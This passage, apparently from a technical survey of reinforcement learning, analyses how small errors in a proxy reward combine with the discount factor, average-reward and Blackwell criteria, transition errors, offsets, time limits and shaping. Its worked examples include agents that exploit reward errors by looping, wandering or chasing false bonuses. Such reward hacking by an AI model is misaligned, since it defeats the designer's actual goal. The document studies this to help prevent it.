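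The horizon matters only when the error and the true loss differ in how often they occur. If a path is truly worse by 0.1 per step and the proxy overvalues it by 0.2 per step, the agent takes it at every discount factor and episode length, and also under the long-run average. If the agent instead chooses between a false bonus of 5 and a true prize of 4 on the same step, and nothing else differs, it takes the bonus at every discount factor and episode length, but an average-reward agent is indifferent.

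#### Late and repeated bonuses

A one-off error also has to come early to mislead a short-sighted agent. Suppose the false bonus of 5 arrives ten steps after the choice, while the worse path gives 0.1 less reward at every step from the start. At γ = 0.5 the bonus is worth only 5 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.005, against a loss of 0.2, and the agent takes the better path. At γ = 0.9 the bonus is worth 1.74 against a loss of 1, and the agent takes the worse path. At γ = 0.98 it is worth 4.09 against a loss of 5, and the agent takes the better path again. Only discount factors between about 0.79 and 0.97 lead to the wrong choice, so raising γ can first create the problem and then remove it.

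If the bonus arrives after 50 steps, the worse path never has the higher return, whatever the discount factor. By then the reward lost on that path already equals the bonus, and discounting reduces the bonus more than it reduces those earlier losses.

Many errors fall between the two types because the agent can collect them repeatedly but not on every step. Suppose the false bonus of 5 returns every k steps. Under the long-run average, it adds 5/k per step, so it outweighs the true loss of 0.1 per step if k is less than 50. Under discounting, it outweighs the loss if k is less than about 69 at γ = 0.99, and for every k at γ = 0.9. Whether an error counts as persistent therefore depends on the time between repeats, the agent's horizon and the size of the true loss.

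### When the agent and the designer use different criteria

So far each agent's mistake has been measured by that agent's own criterion, but a designer may care about a different one, such as total reward over 1,000 steps. The loss is then measured by applying the designer's criterion and the true reward to the behavior that the agent's criterion and the proxy reward produce.

The next table puts the two examples together. The loop has an error of 0.05 per step, and the false bonus is 5 on the first step. The last four columns give the true loss as four designers would measure it.

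| Agent's criterion | What the agent does | Designer uses γ = 0.9 | Designer uses γ = 0.99 | Designer uses 1,000-step total | Designer uses long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Loop** | | | | | |
| γ = 0.9, γ = 0.99 or 100 steps | finishes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 0.999 or 1,000 steps | loops | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Long-run average | loops | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **False bonus** | | | | | |
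| γ = 0.9 | takes the worse path | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 per step |
| γ = 0.99 or 0.999 | takes the better path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 or 1,000 steps | takes the better path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-run average | takes the better path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the bonus example, the choice made by the agent with γ = 0.9 reduces its discounted true reward by 1, out of a possible 10, and its total true reward over 1,000 steps by 100. An engineer who tested this agent on its discounted true reward would see a modest problem, much smaller than if they had added up its reward over a long run. In the loop example, an engineer who measured only the long-run average would see no problem, even though the agent never finishes the task.

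The bound of 2ε per step no longer limits the designer's loss when the designer's criterion differs from the agent's. Suppose the bonus of 5 were real, so that the proxy had no errors. The agent with γ = 0.9 would still take it, because by its own criterion it gains 5 and loses 1. A designer who counts the total over 1,000 steps would lose 95. The agent acts as it did when the bonus was an error, but the mistake is now in the discount factor instead of the reward function.

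Giving the agent the designer's own criterion is not always best either. A designer who cares about 1,000 steps and trains the agent on the 1,000-step total gets the right choice in the bonus example but loses 10 in the loop example. An agent with γ = 0.99 gets both right, as would one with any discount factor between 0.98 and 0.995, because these values are high enough for the agent to reject the bonus and low enough for it to reject the loop.

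The range of safe discount factors shrinks as the errors grow. If the prize and the true loss per step stay the same, some discount factor gives the right choice in both examples only if the loop's error per step times the false bonus is less than 1. Here the product is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. If the loop's error were 0.25 per step, the product would be 1.25, and every discount factor would give the wrong choice in at least one example. To find the safe range, a designer needs to know roughly how large both errors are, and could probably use that knowledge to correct the reward function instead.

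### Errors in the transition probabilities

An agent that plans with a learned model or trains in a simulator can also have the wrong transition probabilities. The effect of these errors depends on the horizon very differently from the effect of reward errors.

The standard comparison is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It bounds how far a policy's score in an inaccurate model can be from its true score. Let ε_T be the largest transition error for any state and action, found by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. Moving a probability of 0.005 from one next state to another gives ε_T = 0.01, because one probability falls and the other rises. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lobel and Parr give the original discounted bound as

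ε/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²),

and the bound for an episode of T steps as

εT + ε_T × T(T − 1)/4.

The reward error term grows in proportion to the horizon, and the transition error term grows roughly with the horizon's square. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that the reward error is less severe and leaves it out of a later bound as inessential. In the version of the lemma in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), the transition term is also proportional to the largest possible reward, because a wrong transition can make the agent miss all the reward it would have received afterwards.

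For long horizons, the original bound is too pessimistic. At γ = 0.999 and ε_T = 0.01, its transition term is 4,995, although no policy can earn more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof counts a fresh error on every step, until the model has misplaced more than the entire probability. They keep track of how much of the true and predicted distributions still overlaps, and prove that the error is at most

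1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They also show that the error can be exactly this large. In their example, an agent in one state actually receives a reward of 1 on every step forever. In the model, the agent receives 1 − ε in that state and, on each step, has probability ε_T/2 of moving to a second state, where the reward is 0 forever. This small probability of leaving has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

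Their formulas give the following errors per step for two mistakes of similar size: a reward that is 0.01 too low and a leak with probability 0.005. The last row comes from applying the long-run average to the same example.

| Criterion | Reward 0.01 too low | Leak of 0.005 per step |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.043 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.331 |
| γ = 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.833 |
| 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.212 |
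| 1,000 steps | 0.01 | 0.801 |
| Long-run average | 0.01 | 1 |

An error in a policy's score can make an agent choose a worse policy. Suppose the agent can also take a path that gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. With the false leak in its model, an agent with γ = 0.99 still stays in the state that gives a reward of 1, because its predicted score per step there is 0.669. At γ = 0.999 the predicted score is only 0.167, so the agent takes the other path and gets 0.5 less per step than it would by staying. A reward error of 0.01 could never reduce its reward by more than 0.02 per step.

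#### Sudden changes in the gain

Under the long-run average, any positive probability per step of falling into a permanent worthless state lowers the gain from 1 to 0. Even if that probability is one in a million, the agent eventually falls in and stays there. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) gives the reverse case, where a state with zero reward can lead to a state with a reward of 1 at every step forever. The first state's gain is 1 if the probability of that transition is positive, however small, and 0 if it is zero.

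Reward errors can't cause such a jump in a policy's gain, because they leave the agent's movements unchanged. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* gives a bound that separates the two. If a policy has the same gain from every starting state, then changing the rewards by at most ε and the transitions by at most ε_T changes its gain by at most

ε + ½ × (bias span) × ε_T.

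The bias span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias over all starting states. In the leaky model, an agent in the good state earns 1 per step for an average of 200 steps before it falls, so the bias span is 200 and the transition term is ½ × 200 × 0.01 = 1. If the leak is ten times smaller, the agent stays ten times longer, so the span rises to 2,000 and the term is still 1.

Researchers who work on robust average-reward problems, which allow for the worst transition probabilities in some set, look for conditions that limit the bias span. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Chen and Chi, 2026) assumes that every policy eventually settles into a single group of states, whatever the transition probabilities in the set. If up to a fraction σ of the probability can move to other next states, the best guaranteed gain is at most σH₀ below the best gain in the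 original model. H₀ is the bias span of the best policy in that model, or 1 if that span is less than 1. With σ = 0.001 and H₀ = 50, the drop is at most 0.05 per step. But the paper also proves that H₀ can be any number from 1 upwards, so a small σ alone doesn't guarantee a small drop.

A stronger guarantee is available if the agent can get from any state to any other. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) uses the diameter D, the expected number of steps for the hardest such journey when the agent takes the quickest route. The bias span of the best policy is at most D when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the model allows the same transitions as the real environment, and only their probabilities and the rewards are wrong, a combined error smaller than

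(gap in gain)/(4D)

can't make a worse policy look best. The gap is the difference between the best gain and the next best. With a gap of 0.1 and a diameter of 50, the combined error has to stay below 0.0005. If only the rewards are wrong, the bound of 2ε per step allows any error below 0.05, whatever the diameter.

Requiring the model to allow the same transitions excludes the leak, which adds a transition that doesn't exist. It also excludes a model that misses a small but real chance of permanent damage. Wang and Si (2025) point out in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* that in robust problems it may be unclear in advance which states the agent can keep moving between, because this depends on both its policy and the transition probabilities. They give inventory control and service allocation in queues as examples where different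 policies can settle into very different sets of states.

Yang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward function. Adding a uniform reward error to their worst-case approach would not change which policy the agent chooses. If every reward could be up to ε too high, the worst case for any policy would be that all its rewards were ε too high. This would lower every policy's gain by exactly ε and leave the ranking unchanged. To get a different choice, the designer would have to know where the reward function is more likely to be wrong.

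## Blackwell optimality and discount factors close to one

An agent that maximises long-run average reward can waste any finite amount of reward. Suppose two routes lead to the same lagoon, where a boat earns 1 per step forever. One route takes 3 steps and the other takes 3,000, with no reward along either. Both have a gain of 1, so the boat may take either, even though it earns 2,997 fewer points by taking the long one.

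In 1962 David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard, which requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. The short route has the higher discounted sum at every γ between 0 and 1, so the long route fails this test. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible gain. If the reward function is correct, the agent is as far-sighted as an average-reward agent and doesn't waste one-off rewards. If the reward function is slightly wrong, the same priorities can lead to behavior the designer doesn't want.

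### Gain first, then bias

The discounted sum equals gain/(1 − γ), plus the bias, plus terms that vanish as γ approaches 1. For the boat that earned 4, 0, 0 and then 1 per step, the vanishing terms sum to (1 − γ)(2 + γ).

Once γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the higher gain therefore has the higher discounted value, however small the difference in gain, and bias matters only between policies with equal gain. For example, a policy that earns 0.001 more per step beats one whose bias is a million points higher once the effective horizon passes a billion steps.

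Policies can also tie on bias. A single reward of 1 gives a gain of 0 and a bias of 1 whether it arrives on the first step or the second, but the discounted sums are 1 and γ. In 1969 Arthur Veinott turned the remaining terms into further tie-breaks. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) defines each level as the bias computed after replacing the reward in every state with minus the previous level's value there. This gives −1 for the earlier reward and −2 for the later one, so the earlier reward ranks higher.

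A Blackwell-optimal policy is best at every level. In an environment with n states, the first n levels, starting with gain and then bias, are enough to identify such a policy.

### Where the threshold comes from

Blackwell proved that every finite environment has a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the argument. There are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state. For each of these policies and each starting state, the discounted sum is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many values of γ, so there is a largest value below 1 at which any two different ratios are equal. Above that value, the ranking of the policies from each starting state doesn't change, so a policy that is best there stays best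 as γ approaches 1.

The Blackwell threshold is at or below this last meeting point. Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that the best policy can switch back and forth any number of times before γ reaches the threshold, so an engineer can't find it by raising γ until the agent's behaviour stops changing. In their construction, the agent either takes a reward of 1 immediately or starts a short sequence of other rewards. If the sequence is roughly 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60, the best choice changes at γ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

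Errors in the proxy reward could produce this pattern. Suppose the true sequence is 0.90 followed by zeros, so taking the 1 is right, and the proxy's other four numbers are one-off errors that happen to cancel out. The agent then chooses correctly at γ = 0.5, wrongly at 0.7 and correctly again at 0.9.

### The loop with a small error

The agent in the earlier example can either finish its task for a prize of B or enter a worthless loop with a proxy reward of ε per step. When the proxy has no error (ε = 0), the two options tie under the average criterion, but only finishing is Blackwell optimal, because its bias is B and the loop's is 0.

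With any ε above 0, the Blackwell-optimal agent loops, like the average-reward agent, however large the prize. The prize only affects the threshold, which is

γ_B = 1 − ε/B

when ε is smaller than B. For a prize of 10 and an error of one millionth, the threshold is 0.9999999. When the error is exactly 0, the threshold drops to 0, because finishing is then best at every discount factor.

A fixed γ therefore hides any error below (1 − γ)B, but this protection is accidental. If the prize is 10 and the error is 0.01, an engineer might train an agent at γ = 0.99, see it finish every time and conclude that the reward function is sound. The same reward function at γ = 0.9999 produces an agent that loops.

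### How close to one the threshold can be

An upper bound on the threshold lets researchers find a Blackwell-optimal policy with an ordinary discounted algorithm. If they know the threshold is below 0.9999, for example, they can run the algorithm with a discount factor of 0.9999. Grand-Clément and Petrik gave the first such bound for single-agent problems that needs no assumption about which states lead to which, though it does require rewards and probabilities to be fractions with a common denominator.

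They write the γ at which two policies tie as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. Two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together, so the tie must be some distance below 1, but the guaranteed distance is tiny. For the loop with B = 10 and ε = 0.01, modelled with two states, their formula guarantees Blackwell optimality only for effective horizons above about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ steps, when the true threshold is 1,000 steps.

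Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, come much closer. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials. They also replace γ with the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, so that they need to keep roots away from 0 instead of 1. In the loop example, multiplying the rewards by 100 turns them into the whole numbers 1,000 and 1, and the two choices tie when

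999ρ − 1 = 0.

A polynomial with whole-number coefficients can have a positive root close to 0 only if one of its coefficients is large. If the error were ten times smaller, the 999 would become 9,999 and the root would be about ten times closer to 0.

Their general bound is

1/(1 − γ_B) ≤ 1 + 4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × C,

where n is the number of states, W is the largest reward after scaling all rewards to whole numbers, and M is the common denominator of the transition probabilities. C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects, rounding the half down. For the loop, W = 1,000, M = 1 and C = 3, so a horizon of about 12,000 steps is certain to be enough.

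The bound depends on W, so it gives no fixed safe horizon when errors can be arbitrarily small. If the loop's error is one millionth, W rises to ten million and the bound to 120 million steps. Allamigeon and colleagues note that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. This is because the threshold, 1 − ε/B, approaches 1 as the error shrinks, even though the environment still has only two states.

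#### A reward that is hard to reach

Random transitions can raise the threshold much faster. Allamigeon and colleagues construct environments where the horizon at the threshold is at least about (2W − 1) × Mⁿ⁻¹. In a version with five states, the agent can either wait, with a reward of 0, or take a reward of −1 to attempt a sequence of four steps. Each step succeeds with probability 1/10, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. If all four succeed, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step forever. On average, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, so trying is worthwhile only if the agent's horizon is above about 10,000 steps.

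Now suppose that the reward at the end is an error and the true reward there is 0. An agent with γ = 0.99 ignores it. A Blackwell-optimal agent keeps trying to reach it, losing 10,000 points on average before it arrives at a state that is worth nothing. It would do the same if the false reward were 0.001 per step. Adding more unlikely steps makes the error harmless to a wider range of discounted agents, but the Blackwell-optimal agent still pursues the false reward.

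Even in deterministic environments, the threshold can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states. But a discounted agent needs a much shorter horizon to achieve the highest gain than to break every tie correctly. Allamigeon and colleagues' bound for the gain alone in these environments grows roughly as Wn³, which matches a result from 1996. With 20 states and W = 1,000, the bound is about 5.3 million steps. Beyond that horizon, a discounted agent always achieves the highest proxy gain, so it is as exposed to persistent errors as an average-reward agent.

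### Random errors in every reward

These bounds cover the worst case. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, 2026) studies games in which an adversary chooses the rewards and a small, independent random amount is then added to each. The aim was to explain why a standard algorithm runs quickly in practice. The results cover two-player games, with a single agent as a special case, but only if the moves have no random outcomes.

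They first show that, above the threshold, the part of the best discounted sum other than gain/(1 − γ) is at most 4n times the largest reward. If two options differ clearly in gain, the difference therefore takes over at a moderate horizon. The threshold is very close to 1 only if two options nearly tie without tying exactly, and random noise makes such near-ties unlikely. The probability that the horizon at the threshold is longer than x is at most

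92m²n²(φ + 1) × (1 + ln(mx)/θ)/x.

Here n is the number of positions, m is the number of possible moves, and φ and θ describe the noise. If the errors are uniformly distributed between −b and b, then φ = 1/(2b) and θ = 1/b.

For the loop with a prize of 1 and errors of up to 0.01, this guarantees with 99 per cent probability that a horizon of about 20 million steps is long enough. A direct calculation for this example gives about 5,000. If the errors are ten times smaller, both figures rise roughly tenfold. Smaller errors weaken the guarantee because they leave near-ties closer together.

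A short threshold only means that a discounted agent needs just a short horizon to choose the Blackwell-optimal policy, which may be a bad one. In the loop example, the gain of looping is now the random error in the loop, the gain of finishing is the random error in the final state, and either is equally likely to be larger. The table gives the probability that the agent loops instead of collecting its prize of 1.

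| Largest random error per step | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Blackwell optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 12% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A more accurate reward function helps the discounted agents but not the Blackwell-optimal agent, which abandons the prize half the time no matter how small the errors are.

Asadi and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1, random noise leaves exactly one Blackwell-optimal policy. Two separate loops almost never have exactly equal gains after noise, so the bias rarely determines the choice between them. It still determines the choice between routes to the same loop. The two routes to the lagoon have the same gain whatever the errors in the lagoon, and a Blackwell-optimal boat takes the short one unless errors along the way outweigh the 2,997 points.

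### Learning the best policy from data

An agent that learns its rewards from experience faces a related difficulty. Boone and Tuynman give an example with two policies and one unknown number, θ. The first policy can collect an immediate reward of 3 and eventually earns 2 per step. The second has an immediate reward of 0 and eventually earns 2 + θ per step. If θ is above 0, the second policy is better in the long run. Otherwise, the first is better.

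Observed rewards are noisy, so the agent can only estimate θ. If θ is 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 40,000 observations before its estimate is two standard errors above 0. If θ is exactly 0, no amount of data can prove it, because a slightly positive value always remains possible. Acting on the current estimate doesn't work either, because the estimate will repeatedly be slightly above 0.

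Boone and Tuynman's algorithm estimates the environment, treats actions as tied if their long-run effects differ by less than a tolerance, and uses the bias to choose between them. The tolerance shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/4), where t is the number of steps, so it is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. They prove that if the agent can get from any state to any other, the probability of recommending a wrong policy falls to 0 at every level of the hierarchy, including Blackwell optimality.

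Knowing when to stop is harder, because an algorithm can stop after a finite time and guarantee its answer with a chosen confidence only if the environment has a unique Bellman-optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if taking a different action once and then returning to the policy can't improve the gain, and can't improve the bias without lowering the gain. The uniqueness condition is the same whether the goal is the best gain, the best bias or full Blackwell optimality. In the example with θ = 0, no algorithm can give this guarantee.

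All these guarantees concern the rewards the agent observes. If the true θ is 0 but a systematic error makes it appear to be 0.01, more data only makes the agent more certain of the wrong value. The shrinking tolerance would probably also delay the damage. The algorithm would recommend the right policy while the tolerance was well above 0.01 and switch to the wrong one around 100 million steps, so a designer who tested only the first million steps would not see the problem.

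### The agent that always postpones

Blackwell's theorem assumes a finite environment. In an infinite one, a patient agent may never collect its reward. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* gives the example of an agent that can claim a reward of (k − 1)/k only once, in any round k it chooses, and so always gains by waiting.

Discounting puts a limit on the wait. Claiming in round k + 1 beats claiming in round k only if

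γ > 1 − 1/k².

An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore claims in round 10, where it is indifferent between claiming and waiting one more round. At γ = 0.9999 it waits until round 100, and at γ = 0.999999 until round 1,000. Because the optimal wait keeps growing as γ approaches 1, no plan is optimal for every γ close to 1, so this environment has no Blackwell-optimal policy.

The reward depends on the round number, so a model of the problem needs a separate state for each round, and so infinitely many states. The proof of Blackwell's theorem takes the largest γ below 1 at which two policies tie. That step fails here because ties occur at γ = 1 − 1/k² for every k, so there is no largest one.

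In a finite environment whose state doesn't record the round number, waiting returns the agent to the same state. A policy that waits once therefore waits forever and earns nothing, so it is better to claim the reward. If the state records the round number up to 1,000 and the reward then stops growing, a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, and it waits until round 1,000 to collect 0.999.

A tiny error can create the same problem. Suppose the reward is truly worth 1 whenever the agent claims it, but the proxy undervalues it by 0.01/k in round k. The error never exceeds 0.01, yet an agent that maximises its undiscounted total waits forever and never collects the reward. With γ = 0.99, the agent claims it in the first round, because discounting over one round lowers the reward's value by more than the false improvement raises it.

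### Whether Blackwell optimality is safer

Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest gain. If a persistent error gives the highest proxy gain only to bad policies, every Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore bad. The tie-breaks can't correct this because they only choose among policies with the highest gain. For persistent errors, Blackwell optimality is no safer than the average criterion, and both are riskier than discounting with a horizon too short to make exploiting the error worthwhile.

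Under Blackwell optimality, as under the average criterion, a one-off false bonus cannot outweigh a difference in gain. But when two policies have the same gain, Blackwell optimality counts one-off rewards in full, so a policy that collects a false bonus of 5 ranks above one that collects a true prize of 4. If every policy eventually ends the task, all gains are 0 and a Blackwell-optimal policy maximises the total reward, including any errors.

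Blackwell optimality improves on the average criterion by preventing the agent from wasting reward when it chooses among policies with equal average reward. This leads to better behaviour when the reward function is right, but offers little protection when the reward function is wrong.

A designer could get some protection by keeping Boone and Tuynman's tolerance fixed instead of letting it shrink, although they propose it only for noisy data. If every reward is within ε of its true value, two policies with equal true gains differ by at most 2ε in proxy gain. In the loop example, an agent that treated differences of up to 2ε as ties would compare the biases and finish the task. But it could also pass over a policy that is truly better by up to 4ε per step, twice the worst-case loss without the tolerance. The designer would need to know how large the errors might be, but not which rewards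 contain them.

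## Using a reward function under a criterion it was not made for

Engineers often keep a reward function but raise the discount factor, remove a time limit, or use the function with another team's algorithm. A feature of the reward function that made no difference before can then determine what the agent does. The simplest example is a constant added to every reward.

### A constant added to every reward

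Adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in an endless task. The same is true in an episode of exactly T steps, where it adds cT to every policy's total reward. But if the agent can end the episode, c acts as a reward for staying if it is positive, or a penalty if it is negative.

In an invented example, an agent starts in a corridor, ten steps from a goal and one step from a pit. Reaching the goal gives a true reward of 5, falling into the pit gives 0, and both end the episode. The agent can also wander the corridor indefinitely. The table gives the total reward for three plans.

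| Offset per step | Straight to the goal | Into the pit | Wander, then reach the goal on step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | −1 | −95 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| +1 | 15 | 1 | 105 |

With an offset of −1, the pit is the best choice because it ends the penalties soonest. With an offset of +1, each extra step adds 1, so the agent gains by delaying the goal as long as it can.

Discounting changes how large the offset must be to have these effects.

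| Criterion | The pit is best if the offset is below | Wandering forever is best if the offset is above |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | −0.0098 | 5 |
| γ = 0.9 | −0.35 | 0.56 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.53 | 0.051 |
| Total reward, no time limit | −0.56 | 0 |

A longer horizon makes the agent more sensitive to a positive offset, which it can collect forever, and less sensitive to a negative one. With a short horizon of γ = 0.5, the prize has a discounted value of only 0.0098 at the start of the corridor, so a penalty of 0.01 per step is enough to send the agent into the pit.

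Both effects also appear in the undiscounted total, so the discount factor doesn't cause them. They disappear at every discount factor if the offset continues after the episode ends, because the goal, the pit and wandering then all collect c forever. Sending the agent back to the start after each ending also works under the long-run average. Going to the goal each time then earns 0.5 + c per step, while the pit and wandering earn c, so the goal is best whatever the offset. Like the agent in the corridor, a language model that decides when to end its answer controls when its episode ends, which is one reason the treatment of response length matters in training.

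### Learned rewards that favour surviving or stopping

Constant offsets can enter a reward function without anyone choosing them. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found them in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action in a given state came from the expert, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's.

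One common formula for this reward is −log(1 − D), which is always positive. Another is log D, which is always negative. The usual algorithms give no reward after an episode ends, so the first formula gives the agent an incentive to prolong the episode and the second gives it an incentive to end the episode, even if the discriminator has learned nothing.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from state 2 to state 1 and go round again before finishing. The expert never makes the return move, so its reward is close to 0. The expert's route beats the extra loop only if

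reward for the first move < ((1 − γ²)/γ) × reward for the final move.

If the discriminator has trained on an agent that makes one extra loop, it gives D = 1/2 for the first move and D = 2/3 for the final one. With logarithms to base 10, the rewards are about 0.30 and 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route would be best only if the first reward were below 0.01. That route is worth 0.77, one extra loop raises this to 1.06, and looping forever is worth about 15. With these rewards, the expert's route is best only when γ is below about 0.73. The discriminator would keep changing as the agent changed, so these numbers describe the agent's incentive at one moment and don't predict where training would end.

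Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect of the offset in an experiment with the simulated Hopper robot. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, so the agent received the same positive reward on each step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent trained to copy the demonstrated actions directly. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward was enough to teach it to stay up.

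The same formula failed in tasks where speed matters. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People provided the demonstrations in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward, the agent completely failed to learn the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations.

A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative but doesn't avoid the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

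The remedy was to let the algorithm learn a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode. If that reward is rₐ per step, finishing adds γrₐ/(1 − γ) to the return, and the agent no longer has a built-in reason to avoid or seek the end. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a difficulty remains in tasks where only some endings count as success. In the corridor, for example, the goal and the pit would share one learned reward for finishing.

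### Time limits that count as endings

A time limit can be part of the task, as in a race to score points within five minutes, or it can be only a convenience for training. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that confusing the two changes what the agent maximises.

Many algorithms update their estimate of a state's value by moving it toward a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. At a true ending there is no next state, so the target is the reward alone. If the algorithms use that same target when a training time limit interrupts an endless task, they count all later reward as zero. For an agent that earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, the correct value is 100, but the target at each interruption is 1.

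For endless tasks, Pardo and colleagues keep adding the estimated value of the next state when time runs out. For tasks with a real deadline, they instead tell the agent how much time remains. They compared these methods in a small grid where one corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, and an episode lasts three steps.

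- The standard agent, which treated the time limit as an ending and couldn't see the clock, always headed for the nearest prize, even when it couldn't arrive in time.
- The agent with a clock went to the nearest prize if it had time and otherwise stood still.
- The agent that kept adding future value learned to head for the most rewarding prize, which is right if the time limit isn't part of the task.

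In Hopper, too, the same reward function led to very different behaviour. With episodes of 300 steps, an agent that knew how much time remained learned to hop forward and then throw itself towards the finish just before time ran out, which would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. An agent that didn't know the time remaining, trained on undiscounted rewards, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright. An agent trained on episodes of a few hundred steps, but with the value of future rewards added at the time limit, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

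*Learning to Locomote* (2020) found similar improvements from this correction in other simulated walking tasks, especially where agents often reach the time limit. It also notes that researchers often overlook this choice or don't document it, so someone who reuses a published reward function may not know how its designers treated the end of an episode.

### Shaping rewards at a different discount factor

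Designers often add shaping rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, and these can distract it. In one early case, an agent that earned extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids such loops. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state, usually higher for states closer to the goal, and adds

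γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Moving to a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent at least as much.

The additions cancel over time. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards is

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀),

which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's score therefore changes by the same amount. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the reward function can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, more changes are safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) lists all those that preserve the optimal policies.

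A constant offset is a special case of potential-based shaping. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 100 everywhere gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 per step. For the shaping terms to cancel in a task that ends, the designer must either continue the −1 per step after the ending or give the final state a potential of 0, which makes the shaping reward on the last step −100. In the corridor, the −1 offset was added without either correction, so it changed the agent's choice.

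#### What remains when γ changes

The terms cancel only if the shaping formula and the agent use the same discount factor. Suppose a designer makes the shaping reward for γ₁, but the agent uses γ₂. The shaping reward can be split into two parts:

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is correct shaping for γ₂, so it has no effect on the ranking. The agent is left with an extra reward of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) on every step. Under the long-run average, the corresponding split is

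γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ₁)Φ(s′).

The bracket now adds up to the final potential minus the starting potential, which averages to 0 over a long run. The remaining term, −(1 − γ₁)Φ(s′), is a penalty for being in states with a high potential.

Suppose an agent at a junction chooses between two places, A and B, and then stays there forever. The junction and A have a potential of 0, and B has a potential of 100. The true reward at A is 0.5 per step. The shaping is correct for γ₁ = 0.99. The table shows the shaped reward per step at B in two cases, one where B is truly better than A and one where it is worse.

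| Agent's criterion | Leftover reward at B | Apparent reward if B truly pays 1 | Apparent reward if B truly pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | +9 | 10 | 9 |
| γ = 0.98 | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| γ = 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| γ = 0.999 | −0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Long-run average | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If the true reward at B is 1, the agent with γ = 0.999 and the agent that maximizes the long-run average wrongly choose A. If the true reward at B is 0, the agents with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.98 wrongly choose B. Only discount factors between 0.985 and 0.995 give the right choice in both cases. The agent receives the leftover reward on every step at B, so the error persists. The leftover is proportional to the potential, so it can be large even when γ₁ and γ₂ are close.

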